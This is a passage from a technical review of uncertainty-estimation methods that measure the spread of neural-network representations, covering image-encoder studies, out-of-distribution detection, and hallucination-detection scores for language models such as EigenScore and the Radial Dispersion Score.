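Adding spread raised the isolation forest's AUROC on two of the three datasets, but its accuracy fell from 77–80% to 62–65%. The support vector machine became much worse than guessing. Both detectors are weak even without spread, so their results are better evidence of how hard it is to combine several scores without examples than of how useful spread is.

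Nguyen and colleagues plotted the distribution of spread but never reported an AUROC for it, so their experiments can't show whether spread alone would do better or worse than softmax confidence. The experiments do suggest that spread adds information to the other measures. In the random forests, the spread at the third layer was about as important as the entropy of the average output. In a simulation with random matrices, cosine spread had correlations of 0.08 or less with mutual information, entropy and softmax confidence. However, the simulation contained no trained network and no pictures, and a score that is only noise would also be uncorrelated with the others. The improvement on real data is better evidence, but only for detecting unfamiliar inputs, since none of these experiments tested whether spread predicts the classifier's mistakes.

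### Altered copies of a picture

Using altered copies of a picture requires neither dropout nor any change to the network. Ardeshir and Azizan (2022) tested this approach in *Uncertainty in Contrastive Learning* on encoders trained by comparing pictures. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each training picture, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. It pulls the representations of the two copies together and pushes those of other pictures away. SupCon also uses labels, so it pulls together the representations of different pictures from the same class.

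Ardeshir and Azizan trained a ResNet-18 with each method on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100. At test time they altered each picture in the same ways and added up the variances of all entries of the representation. This needs only the encoder. They rescaled every vector to length one, so differences in length can't explain their results. For comparison, they fitted Gaussian distributions to the training representations and also trained a classifier on top of the encoder. These are the results with SimCLR:

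| Trained on | Unfamiliar data | AUROC, spread | AUROC, density | AUROC, softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Birds | 0.766 | 0.590 | 0.745 |
| CIFAR-10 | Street numbers | 0.393 | 0.960 | 0.918 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.645 | 0.773 | 0.858 |
| CIFAR-100 | Birds | 0.783 | 0.598 | 0.783 |
| CIFAR-100 | Street numbers | 0.365 | 0.810 | 0.789 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.610 | 0.515 | 0.670 |

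An AUROC of 0.393 means that a street number usually had a smaller spread than a familiar photograph. Reversing the score wouldn't fix this, because it already ranked birds in the right order. With SupCon, the AUROC for street numbers was about 0.55, little better than guessing. Across both training methods, spread beat softmax confidence in only one of twelve comparisons and equalled it in another.

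On familiar pictures, spread did better at predicting which ones the classifier would misclassify. Its AUROC for failure detection was 0.65 on both datasets with SimCLR, and 0.83 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on CIFAR-100 with SupCon. Spread beat density in three of these four cases, but softmax confidence beat spread in all four, with AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89. Softmax confidence has the advantage of a classifier trained on labels, while spread is available before anyone has chosen a task, so an AUROC of 0.83 is respectable.

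Ardeshir and Azizan offer two explanations for the failure on street numbers. One is that the street numbers vary so little that the encoder places them all close together. The other is that altering an input tests for uncertainty in the data, so the method suits aleatoric uncertainty better than epistemic uncertainty. The failure-detection results partly support the second explanation, but the good results on birds don't fit it well.

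Averaging the densities of the altered copies, however, gave a higher AUROC than the density of the original picture in all twelve comparisons. With SupCon trained on CIFAR-10, for example, the AUROC on street numbers rose from 0.977 to 0.995.

### Training that removes the spread

A small spread on unfamiliar pictures is less surprising once one looks at what the training rewards. Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Potential of Probabilistic Embeddings in Self-Supervised Learning*, describe a method called VICReg, whose training penalty includes the average squared distance between two altered copies,

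$$\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|z_i-z_i'\|^2,$$

where $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are the vectors for the two copies of picture $i$, $n$ is the number of pictures in a batch, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. This distance is proportional to the variance of the two vectors, so training minimises the same quantity that a user would later compute as a measure of uncertainty.

If the encoder learned to ignore the alterations completely, every picture would have zero spread, and the AUROC would be 0.5. Real encoders don't ignore them completely, partly because the penalty applies to the output of a small additional network that users discard after training. How familiar and unfamiliar pictures rank by spread then depends on how well the encoder's learned invariance carries over to unfamiliar pictures. Invariance to changes in brightness, for example, could easily carry over from photographs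 of animals to photographs of house numbers.

SimCLR also pushes apart the representations of different pictures, but only for training pictures. An encoder that was not trained to separate house numbers may map them all, together with their altered copies, to a small region. This agrees with Ardeshir and Azizan's first explanation and would account for an AUROC below 0.5, but they did not test it by changing the training.

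Training with dropout also rewards stable answers. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, that stability apparently carried over less well to unfamiliar pictures, since the angles between passes were larger for letters than for digits. Training for stability can thus make spread either larger or smaller on unfamiliar inputs, and a user has to test which happens.

The choice of alterations also matters. Ardeshir and Azizan assume that none of them changes the correct answer in the user's task. Colour, for example, may be irrelevant to whether a picture shows a bird but essential for identifying the species. An encoder that ignores changes in colour would have a small spread on a picture of a bird even though it had lost information needed to identify the species.

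### Encoders that output a distribution

Some encoders output two vectors for each input, one for the mean of a distribution and one for the variance of each entry. During training, the encoder draws random vectors from this distribution. At test time, a user can read the variance from a single pass.

Janiak and colleagues added learned variances to VICReg and a related method, Barlow Twins. They trained ResNet-18 encoders on CIFAR-10 and used textures, scenes and small ImageNet pictures as unfamiliar data. For each input, they computed the mean and standard deviation of its learned variances. The results below are for the version that places the distribution in the additional small network.

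| Score | AUROC, VICReg | AUROC, Barlow Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the variances | 0.788 | 0.691 |
| Standard deviation of the variances | 0.781 | 0.831 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.801 | 0.803 |
| Softmax entropy | 0.827 | 0.831 |

The best variance-based score performed as well as softmax entropy without using any labels. This result, which Janiak and colleagues present as strong, depends heavily on the settings. A penalty keeps the learned distributions close to a standard normal distribution, and its weight partly determines the size of the variances. Across the settings in their appendix, the standard deviation of the variances had an AUROC between 0.594 and 0.805 for Barlow Twins, while softmax confidence stayed between 0.742 and 0.801. The 0.831 in the main results doesn't appear in that breakdown. Choosing the best setting requires unfamiliar examples.

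The best score in the table came from a measure of how unevenly the variance is divided among the entries, not of the total variance, so this measure isn't spread in the usual sense. The mean, which is closer to spread, reached only 0.691 on the same encoder.

On familiar pictures, Janiak and colleagues found that the variance tended to be higher when the classifier was wrong. *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (Jeong, Kim and Hero, 2025) reports nearly the opposite for a version of SimCLR that learns a mean and a variance for each picture. It measures the breadth of each distribution by summing the logarithms of its variances. Typical members of a CIFAR-10 class had the broadest distributions, and odd-looking ones had the narrowest. Pictures on which human labellers disagreed also tended to have narrower distributions. Treating a broad distribution as a sign of uncertainty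 would therefore mean selecting the clearest pictures for checking.

Both groups used a ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, so the difference must come from something else, most likely the training objective. Jeong and colleagues interpret a broad distribution as a sign that a picture has many plausible representations, because the picture shares its features with many others. Alternatively, the sum of logarithms may be the wrong measure, because it describes the distribution before the encoder rescales each random vector to length one. After rescaling, a broader distribution can cover a narrower range of directions. For example, a sideways shift of 2 turns a mean vector of length 10 by 11 degrees, while a shift of 1 turns a mean vector of length 2 by 27 degrees. If typical pictures have longer mean vectors, rescaling could change the order of pictures by spread.

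Other training objectives may give learned variances a clearer meaning. Jeong and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Kirchhof and co-authors that one such objective recovers the true aleatoric uncertainty in the limit. Even so, recovering aleatoric uncertainty wouldn't make the variance a good detector of unfamiliar inputs. Nguyen and colleagues mention that an earlier method with learned distributions (Oh and co-authors, 2018) did not work well on new classes.

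### Random activation functions

*Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (Sarhangzadeh, Shebly and Oner, 2026) varies the network by randomly applying one of two activation functions at each unit, such as ReLU or the smoother SiLU. For an input of 2, ReLU outputs 2 and SiLU outputs 1.76, whereas dropout would sometimes switch the unit off and output 0. The network trains with this random switching and makes five passes at test time.

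The score is the variance of the class probabilities across the passes, so it measures disagreement between predictions rather than spread of representations. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset and street numbers as the unfamiliar one, its AUROC was 0.951. The outputs for altered copies gave 0.936, five separately trained networks 0.919, and dropout 0.842. The result for altered copies is much higher than the 0.393 that Ardeshir and Azizan got from representations on the same pair of datasets. However, their encoder had learned without labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of measuring outputs instead of representations.

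The advantage over other methods is hard to judge because Sarhangzadeh and colleagues did not compare against plain softmax confidence. Their version of Mukhoti and co-authors' density score reached 0.852, whereas Mukhoti and co-authors reported 0.979 on the same two datasets.

Sarhangzadeh and colleagues examined the hidden layers for another purpose, to estimate how much of the information entering a layer remains in its output. They found that random activation functions preserve more of it than dropout does, which supports their claim that the method does less damage to the representations. The five passes also produce the vectors needed to compute spread, so comparing spread directly with disagreement would take little extra work.

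## Studies that compare separately trained encoders

Training separate encoders takes the most compute of any way to get several representations, because each encoder needs its own training run. It may also be the most informative way, since an accident of one run is unlikely to recur in the others. Park and colleagues tested spread on such encoders in their 2024 conference paper and in a later extended version.

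### Ten training runs

Park and colleagues used SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL to train ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 encoders on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 without labels. SimCLR and MoCo train an encoder to place altered copies of a picture close together and different pictures far apart, while BYOL only trains it to place the copies close together. For every combination of method, network and dataset, they trained ten encoders that differed only in their random seed.

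Park and colleagues then froze the encoders and trained linear heads on many small tasks, each a choice between two classes. CIFAR-10 has 45 pairs of classes and CIFAR-100 has 4,950, and each image is used only in tasks that include its class. To score an image's reliability, they averaged the ten heads' predictions for it on each task, measured the quality of that average, and then averaged the results over the tasks. They measured quality with the Brier score and, separately, with entropy. The Brier score is the better guide to mistakes because entropy measures only how confident the predictions are.

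To compare each uncertainty score with reliability, they used Kendall's tau. It takes all pairs of pictures and subtracts the share that the two measures put in opposite orders from the share that they put in the same order. Without ties, a tau of 0.2 means that 60% of pairs are in the right order. These are the results for ResNet-18 with the Brier score, with signs set so that a positive number is good:

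| Training method and data | Neighbourhood consistency | Distance to nearest reference picture | Vector length | Raw variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, CIFAR-10 | 0.326 | 0.254 | 0.243 | −0.046 |
| SimCLR, CIFAR-100 | 0.259 | 0.064 | 0.065 | −0.171 |
| BYOL, CIFAR-10 | 0.183 | 0.039 | 0.024 | 0.100 |
| BYOL, CIFAR-100 | 0.175 | −0.071 | 0.123 | −0.128 |
| MoCo, CIFAR-10 | 0.365 | 0.309 | 0.271 | 0.032 |
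| MoCo, CIFAR-100 | 0.313 | 0.193 | 0.143 | −0.158 |

With ResNet-50 included, raw variance correlated negatively in eight of twelve cases, including all six with CIFAR-100. Neighbourhood consistency, which measures how much an input's nearest reference pictures overlap across the different spaces, correlated positively in all twelve cases and was the best of the four scores in eleven.

Even the better correlations are modest. For SimCLR on CIFAR-100, neighbourhood consistency put about 63% of pairs of pictures in the right order, and raw variance about 41%. The highest correlation in the table, 0.365, corresponds to 68%. These percentages look worse than the AUROCs of other studies partly because they include many pairs with nearly equal reliability, which no score could be expected to order correctly.

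The theorem about rotated coordinates explains why raw variance could be useless, but not why it so often ranks pictures in the wrong order. One possible reason is that a ResNet's representation contains no negative numbers. Suppose two encoders have four units each, and a vague picture activates all of them equally, giving (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) both times. A clear picture activates one unit strongly, but a different unit in each encoder, giving (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). The vague picture has no spread, while the clear picture's two representations are a cosine distance of 1 apart. Subtracting each encoder's average representation before the comparison would test this explanation. Differences in length can't be the reason, because these results use vectors rescaled to length one.

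The results for neighbourhood consistency didn't depend much on the exact setup. Park and colleagues drew the 5,000 reference pictures five times, and the scores barely changed. Using 100 neighbours worked about best, and the correlation fell with far fewer or far more. Adding encoders helped, but neighbourhood consistency usually beat the other scores even with two.

In every task one of the two answers was correct, so the experiment did not test inputs that belong to no class. Park and colleagues also did not compare their score with softmax confidence. The score is for people who have an encoder but no labelled task yet, and who therefore have no softmax outputs to use.

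### Pictures from other datasets

People often apply general-purpose encoders to data unlike their training data. Park and colleagues simulated this by training encoders on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, then training and testing the heads on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, another set of small photographs.

Neighbourhood consistency did worse on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. Its correlation with the Brier score ranged from 0.012 to 0.156 over the 18 cases, and at 0.012 the ranking is practically random. Plain vector length did better in seven of the 18 cases. For MoCo with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, length had a tau of 0.180 and neighbourhood consistency 0.130. Park and colleagues suggest that length identifies unfamiliar inputs well, and that unfamiliar inputs are more often unreliable.

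This weakens the case for neighbourhood consistency, because a user can read the length from one encoder in a single pass. But length was less dependable. For SimCLR with ResNet-50, it had a tau of 0.110 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.018 on CIFAR-100, where neighbourhood consistency had 0.119. Someone who doesn't know in advance which kind of data will arrive has some reason to accept the extra computation that neighbourhood consistency needs.

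### Noisy copies of one encoder

The single-encoder version, which compares neighbours across copies of one encoder with random noise added to their weights, did nearly as well. On familiar data with SimCLR and ResNet-18, its correlation with the Brier score was 0.278 for CIFAR-10 and 0.172 for CIFAR-100. In the transfer tests, the correlation ranged from 0.038 to 0.175, and vector length did better in four of 18 cases. The method uses the noise strength at which the scores vary most, which was close to the strength with the highest correlation.

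Comparing the two versions' scores directly would be unfair, because the ensemble's score predicts how well ten encoders do together and the noisy copies' score predicts how well the original encoder does alone. But if adding noise to one network gives about the same information as ten training runs, much of what neighbourhood consistency measures may be the local stability of a representation rather than something only separate training can reveal. That makes the single-encoder version the sensible one for most users to try first.

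### Comparing a classifier with a foundation model

Encoders that differ only by seed have the same training pictures, architecture and objective, so anything missing from the training data is missing for all ten. *Great Models Think Alike* (Deng, Xiong and Hooi, 2023) compares encoders that differ more, pairing a classifier's encoder with that of a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data for many uses. It mainly uses a large version of CLIP as the foundation model.

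The method first ranks up to 10,000 training pictures by their cosine similarity to the input, once in the classifier's space and once in the foundation model's. It then checks how high the classifier's $k$ nearest pictures rank in the foundation model's space. A picture at position $i$ contributes $1/\log(i+1)$, and the agreement score $A(x)$ is the total divided by the largest total possible. For example, with $k=2$, if the classifier's two nearest pictures rank first and third for the foundation model, the agreement is 0.92. If they rank tenth and twentieth, it is 0.32. The Jaccard overlap between the two models' pairs of nearest pictures would be 1/3 in the first case and 0 in the second, because it doesn't count pictures outside the foundation model's nearest two, while the agreement score gives them partial credit.

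The agreement score then sets a temperature for each input:

$$\tau(x) = t + t_s\,A(x)$$

The method divides the logits by $\tau(x)$ before the softmax. Deng and colleagues fit $t$ and $t_s$ on labelled validation images, as in ordinary temperature scaling. If $t_s$ is negative, more agreement lowers the temperature and so raises the confidence. With $t=2$ and $t_s=-1$, an agreement of 0.9 gives a temperature of 1.1 and an agreement of 0.3 gives 1.7. Logits of 5, 2 and 0 then produce the same predicted class in both cases, with a confidence of 0.93 in the first and 0.82 in the second.

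Spread here corrects softmax confidence rather than replacing it. The correction can distinguish two pictures with identical logits, which no score computed from the logits alone can do. The reported results always combine agreement with the softmax, so they don't show how well agreement alone would detect mistakes.

### How much the correction helps

Deng and colleagues tested failure detection with a convolutional network and a vision transformer, both pre-trained on larger datasets and fine-tuned. The table gives AUROCs for plain softmax confidence and for the corrected version, which averages agreement over two foundation models, CLIP and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21K (a larger version of ImageNet). The last five rows give results on shifted data. CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 are newly collected test sets, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings.

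| Test data | Convolutional, softmax | Convolutional, corrected | Transformer, softmax | Transformer, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.942 | 0.981 | 0.964 | 0.974 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.884 | 0.910 | 0.927 | 0.931 |
| STL-10 | 0.957 | 0.993 | 0.986 | 0.993 |
| Birds | 0.860 | 0.891 | 0.882 | 0.890 |
| Food | 0.888 | 0.922 | 0.928 | 0.936 |
| ImageNet | 0.862 | 0.864 | 0.854 | 0.874 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.891 | 0.961 | 0.965 | 0.966 |
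| Blurred CIFAR-10 | 0.778 | 0.928 | 0.924 | 0.935 |
| Blurred CIFAR-100 | 0.777 | 0.835 | 0.876 | 0.884 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.839 | 0.841 | 0.829 | 0.848 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.794 | 0.792 | 0.818 | 0.833 |

On blurred CIFAR-10 pictures, the correction cut the convolutional network's share of wrongly ordered pairs from 22% to 7%. It barely helped that network on ImageNet, where ordinary temperature scaling already gave 0.8635 and agreement raised this to 0.8639. On the drawings, the corrected score was slightly worse than plain softmax confidence. For the transformer on ImageNet, about half of the improvement came from ordinary temperature scaling.

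The transformer's results on the easy datasets are also based on few mistakes. It misclassified 0.67% of the 4,000 STL-10 test pictures, or about 27 per run, so a difference of 0.007 in AUROC doesn't mean much.

ImageNet had about ten reference pictures per class (10,000 across 1,000 classes), compared with about 1,000 per class for CIFAR-10. This may partly explain the ImageNet result, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the transformer improved with the same number of pictures.

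The gains seem to depend on the foundation model being good at the task. Deng and colleagues measured how accurately 23 pre-trained encoders classified pictures by their nearest neighbours. This accuracy correlated with the encoder's usefulness for failure detection at 0.83 to 0.96, depending on the dataset. Agreement may therefore work largely by checking the prediction against a better classifier. A simple alternative would be to check whether a picture's nearest neighbours in the foundation model's space belong to the class that the original classifier predicted. The published comparisons don't include this alternative, and I'd want to see it tested before crediting the improvement to the geometry of the two spaces.

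The study compared several ways of measuring agreement between encoders. Averaged over the six familiar datasets and both classifiers, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.911. Agreement over the whole ranking of training pictures had 0.909, the Jaccard overlap of near neighbours 0.926, and the study's own measure, which adds a refinement for near misses, 0.927. So the improvement over softmax confidence comes from looking at near neighbours, and the refinement adds hardly anything.

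In the examples shown, pictures with low agreement between encoders contain several objects or a complex scene, while those with high agreement usually have one prominent object. There are only a handful of examples, but they suggest that disagreement between encoders partly reflects ambiguity in the pictures, and so aleatoric uncertainty.

### The theory behind agreement

Deng and colleagues also give a proof for regression, where the model predicts a number. Let $B(x)$ be the classifier's representation, rescaled to length one, and let $UH(x)$ be the foundation model's representation after the best rotation $U$. Suppose the two linear heads, once rotated into the same coordinates, differ by at most $C$. If the foundation model's prediction is exactly right, then

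$$\text{error}(x) \le (C+\|w\|)\,\|B(x)-UH(x)\| + C,$$

where $w$ is the weight vector of the model's own head. Moving from the foundation model's representation to the classifier's costs at most the distance between them times the length of the head's weights, and the difference between the heads costs at most another $C$.

The inequality depends mainly on the condition that the foundation model is right. It does not apply where both models are wrong, however closely they agree. A second proposition shows that if one space is a nearly distance-preserving copy of the other around an input, agreement must be high. But the argument for using the score requires the converse, that high agreement implies similar spaces, which the proposition doesn't prove. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than these theoretical results.

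### Using several encoders without measuring spread

Using several encoders can also help even if their representations are never compared. In *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bhuyan (2026) fits a separate detector to each of three encoders (CLIP, DINOv2 and a ResNet-50) and uses the result from whichever detector rates the input as most unusual.

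Each detector is a diffusion model, a generative network that can estimate how probable a representation is under the training data. The method converts this estimate into a p-value, the share of held-out familiar pictures with an estimate at least as low. It does this for a raw and a rescaled version of each representation, keeps the smaller p-value, adjusts it for having taken a minimum, and then takes the smallest value across the three encoders. This is similar to measuring distance to the training data separately for each encoder. If a picture gets the same low p-value from all three encoders, the p-values have no spread, but the method still flags the picture.

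The AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data show why one encoder may not be enough:

| Detector | Street numbers | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
| DINOv2 | 0.868 | 0.964 | 0.569 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |
| Smallest p-value of the three | 0.951 | 0.942 | 0.963 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.916 | 0.885 | 0.915 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance, DINOv2 | 0.978 | 0.976 | 0.867 |

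The combination is not the best in any column, but it is the only row without a result below 0.94. Leaving out CLIP lowered the AUROC on street numbers to 0.829, leaving out DINOv2 lowered it on CIFAR-100 to 0.830, and leaving out the ResNet lowered it on corrupted pictures to 0.834.

A low AUROC for detecting corrupted pictures isn't always a fault, because the pictures' labels are still valid and a classifier built on an encoder that ignores blur and noise may still label them correctly. Bhuyan tested only the detection of unfamiliar inputs, so the results don't show which detections would have prevented a mistake.

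Taking the smallest p-value also flags more familiar pictures by mistake. Three independent detectors that each flag 5% of familiar pictures would together flag 14%. To keep the total at 5%, each may flag only about 1.7%, so each misses more unfamiliar pictures. Bhuyan proves that the combination flags at least as many unfamiliar inputs as any single detector at the same threshold. But it also flags more familiar ones, so the proof doesn't guarantee a better AUROC. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and street numbers as the unfamiliar data, CLIP alone reached an AUROC of 0.903, while the combination reached only 0.806.

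An older method uses disagreement between detectors instead. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2019), in *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, ask several generative models how probable an input is. In one variant, each model has its own encoder. If $w_m$ is model $m$'s share of the summed probabilities, the score is

$$D(x)=\frac{1}{\sum_m w_m^2}.$$

When five models give an input equal probabilities, the score is 5, which counts as familiar. If one model's share of the total is 0.96 and the others have 0.01 each, the score is 1.08, which counts as unfamiliar. The score depends only on these shares, so it is also 5 when all five models give an input the same tiny probability. It would therefore miss such an input, which is the kind the smallest p-value detects most easily. The score relies on imperfect models giving different probabilities to unfamiliar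 inputs.

### Shared blind spots

Agreement between encoders is good evidence only if they wouldn't all fail in the same way. The three-encoder combination's failure on street numbers is a partial example of such a shared failure. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the DINOv2 detector had an AUROC of 0.642 and the ResNet detector 0.519, and Bhuyan reports that both gave street numbers a high probability. The three encoders' probabilities had rank correlations of only 0.17 to 0.39 on familiar pictures, which suggested that their judgements were independent, but encoders with low correlation on familiar inputs can evidently still fail together on unfamiliar ones.

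Some of that failure came from the detectors rather than the encoders. Nearest-neighbour distance reached 0.881 with the same DINOv2 representations and 0.770 with those of the ResNet. The representations therefore contained the information needed to recognise many of the street numbers, but the diffusion models didn't use it.

Deng and colleagues provide the closest evidence on the role of training data. For each pair of pre-trained encoders, they correlated the two encoders' agreement scores for the same pictures. Encoders trained on the same dataset produced more similar scores, and architecture mattered less. They recommend choosing foundation models with different training data. Adding the second foundation model raised the convolutional network's AUROC on blurred CIFAR-10 from 0.890 to 0.928, but made practically no difference on food pictures.

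Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, describe a possible blind spot in two networks trained on ImageNet, a ResNet-50 and the smaller MobileNetV2. They averaged the representations of sleeping cats and measured how far other pictures of cats departed from that average. In both networks, standing cats departed no more than other sleeping cats did. The same kind of test separated Indian from Turkish roads. Ponde and colleagues suggest that ImageNet training does not reward a network for distinguishing poses. If so, two such encoders might agree about a cat's neighbours while both being poor at detecting whether it is asleep. But the measure is coarse, and a trained head might still recover the pose.

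None of these studies measures how often encoders make the same mistakes. A direct test would take inputs on which several encoders agree closely and record how often their heads all choose the same wrong class, both for encoders with the same training data and for encoders with different training data. Without such a test, the claim that similar training data lead to shared errors is plausible but only indirectly supported. I think it is likely enough that a user should treat agreement among ten encoders trained with the same recipe but different seeds as weaker evidence than agreement among encoders with different training data.

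### Pictures made to match a familiar one

An attacker can deliberately search for inputs that a detector misses. In *An Algorithm for Out-of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2020) altered X-rays, CT scans and random noise until an ImageNet encoder gave each one almost the same representation as a chosen ImageNet photograph. The altered images still looked nothing like the photographs. Softmax confidence separated the altered images from the photographs with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.65, for both a ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121.

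Such pictures exist because encoders compress their input. The ResNet-18 turns 150,528 pixel values into 512 numbers, so a huge number of pictures must share each representation. Energy scores and distance to training data therefore also fail for such pictures if they are computed only from that representation.

Spread across encoders may have an advantage here. A picture altered to match a photograph in one encoder's space may land somewhere else in another's, and its neighbours in the two spaces would then differ. But Liang and colleagues made separate pictures for each network and did not report whether those made for one deceived the other, so their results can't show how much protection a second encoder gives.

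The protection would probably be weaker against someone who knows all the encoders. Ten representations of 512 numbers each make 5,120 numbers, far fewer than the pixel values, so pictures that match a photograph in all ten spaces should exist. Finding them may be harder, but a similar attack has worked within a single network. When Liang and colleagues matched the features of several layers at once, a Mahalanobis detector that used all those layers had AUROCs between 0.18 and 0.60. One detector, which models the pixels directly and so has no compression to exploit, withstood their method, but such models are hard to fit to large pictures such as medical scans.

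## Studies of language and multimodal models

A language model is a classifier that runs many times for each answer. At every step, a softmax gives a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) in a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and a program picks one to add to the text before the next step. Every token therefore has a softmax confidence, but a user needs one score for the whole answer. The studies here test failure detection because the usual aim is to catch hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements.

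### Token probability as a confidence score

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a 2026 paper on uncertainty in language models, describes the token distribution as the simplest and most common baseline. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) gives two ways to turn it into a score for an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a question $x$. Sequence probability adds up the surprise at each token, and perplexity averages it:

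$$U_{\text{seq}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x), \qquad U_{\text{ppl}} = \frac{1}{T}\,U_{\text{seq}}$$

The average is strictly the logarithm of perplexity, but both rank answers in the same order. Another common score is the entropy of the token distribution averaged over all the steps.

These scores mix uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about the wording. Suppose a model always answers that the capital of Australia is Canberra but is equally likely to write "Canberra", "It's Canberra" or "The capital is Canberra". Each version has a probability of 1/3 and a sequence score of 1.10, the same as if the model were equally likely to name any of three cities. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) notes that entropy also rises when a correct answer has many paraphrases.

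Averaging can also hide a model's doubt about the word that matters. If the model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.4, the one-word answer has a perplexity score of 0.92. If the answer is "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and each of the other five words has a probability of 0.99, the score falls to 0.16, even though the probability of "Sydney" is still 0.4.

### What sampled answers can measure

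To measure uncertainty about an answer's meaning rather than its wording, a user can ask the same question several times and compare the answers. One method, semantic entropy, groups answers with the same meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. The three sentences about Canberra form one group, so their semantic entropy is zero. Other methods turn each answer into a vector and measure the spread of the vectors.

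Sampled answers all come from the same weights, whereas dropout passes and separately trained encoders use different ones. As the number of samples grows, the spread of the answers converges to a fixed property of one model's output distribution. Unlike disagreement between encoders, this spread can't show whether another equally well-trained model would have answered differently.

### EigenScore

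Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, compute spread from the model's own hidden layers. Their method, EigenScore, has four steps:

1. Sample $K=10$ answers to the question.
2. For each answer, take the hidden vector at the last token in the middle layer.
3. Subtract from each vector the average of its own entries, and collect the products of every two vectors in a $K \times K$ matrix $\Sigma$.
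4. Add a small constant $\alpha = 0.001$ to the diagonal and average the logarithms of the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the result:

$$E = \frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma+\alpha I) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\lambda_i$$

The eigenvalues measure how much the vectors extend in each of $K$ independent directions. If all the answers agree, the vectors lie along one line and all but one of the eigenvalues are close to zero, so their logarithms are very negative. Answers with different meanings raise more of the eigenvalues. Chen and colleagues' theoretical reason for using the log-determinant of the covariance matrix is that it gives the entropy of a Gaussian distribution, up to constants.

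They tested LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and OPT-6.7B on four question-answering datasets. An answer counted as correct if its sentence embedding was close enough to that of the reference answer. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA-7B:

| Dataset | Perplexity | Entropy over samples | Word overlap between samples | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.641 | 0.687 | 0.748 | 0.804 |
| SQuAD | 0.575 | 0.701 | 0.749 | 0.815 |
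| Natural Questions | 0.740 | 0.728 | 0.738 | 0.765 |
| TriviaQA | 0.836 | 0.834 | 0.826 | 0.827 |

Much of EigenScore's advantage over perplexity comes simply from comparing several answers. On SQuAD, EigenScore beats perplexity by 0.24, of which word overlap between answers accounts for 0.17 and the hidden vectors for the remaining 0.07.

TriviaQA is the exception, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its answers usually having only one or two words. Such short answers leave little room for doubt about wording, so token probability mostly reflects doubt about the answer itself. This fits the explanation that perplexity is a worse measure of uncertainty for longer answers because it mixes the two kinds of doubt.

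EigenScore's performance depends heavily on its settings. Results improved as the number of samples rose to about 15, and dropped when the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly tokens are chosen, went above 1. Vectors from the first and last layers did much worse than those from the middle, and averaging over tokens did worse than using the last token. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, averages over the tokens of the last layer by default. A poor result for EigenScore with those settings would be little evidence of how well the version that Chen and colleagues recommend performs.

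### The saturation criticism

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025), in *Distance Is All You Need*, object that EigenScore saturates when uncertainty is high, giving many different cases the same maximum value. They define EigenScore as the trace of the covariance matrix, which is the sum of its eigenvalues and equals the variance of the vectors. For unit vectors, it reaches its maximum of 1 whenever the vectors sum to zero, whether they form two opposite clusters or point evenly in all directions.

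The criticism is right about the trace, but Chen and colleagues' formula uses the log-determinant, which behaves differently. Consider ten vectors of length one, each with entries that average zero:

| Arrangement | Log-determinant score | Trace | Sum of straight-line distances from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | −5.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Five and five, at right angles | −5.20 | 0.5 | 7.07 |
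| Five and five, opposite | −5.99 | 1 | 10 |
| Ten directions, all at right angles | 0.00 | 0.9 | 9.49 |

The log-determinant gives opposite clusters the same score as complete agreement, because opposite vectors lie along one line. This is arguably worse than saturating. The log-determinant also rises very little when the answers split evenly between two clusters at right angles. Exact opposites should be rare, because answers to the same question usually have much in common, but an even split between two answers is an ordinary sign of uncertainty.

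### The Radial Dispersion Score

Nguyen, Gupta and Le propose the Radial Dispersion Score (RDS) instead. It needs only the text of the answers, so it also works for models whose hidden layers are not public. They sample $N=10$ answers, turn each into a vector with a small separate sentence encoder, rescale the vectors to length one and add up the distances of the rescaled vectors $u_i$ from their mean $\bar u$:

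$$\mathrm{RDS}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|u_i-\bar u\|_1$$

The subscript means that each distance is the sum of the absolute differences between entries. A weighted variant gives more influence to the answers that the model considers probable:

$$\mathrm{RDS}_w(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i\,\|u_i-\bar u_w\|_1, \qquad \bar u_w=\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i u_i$$

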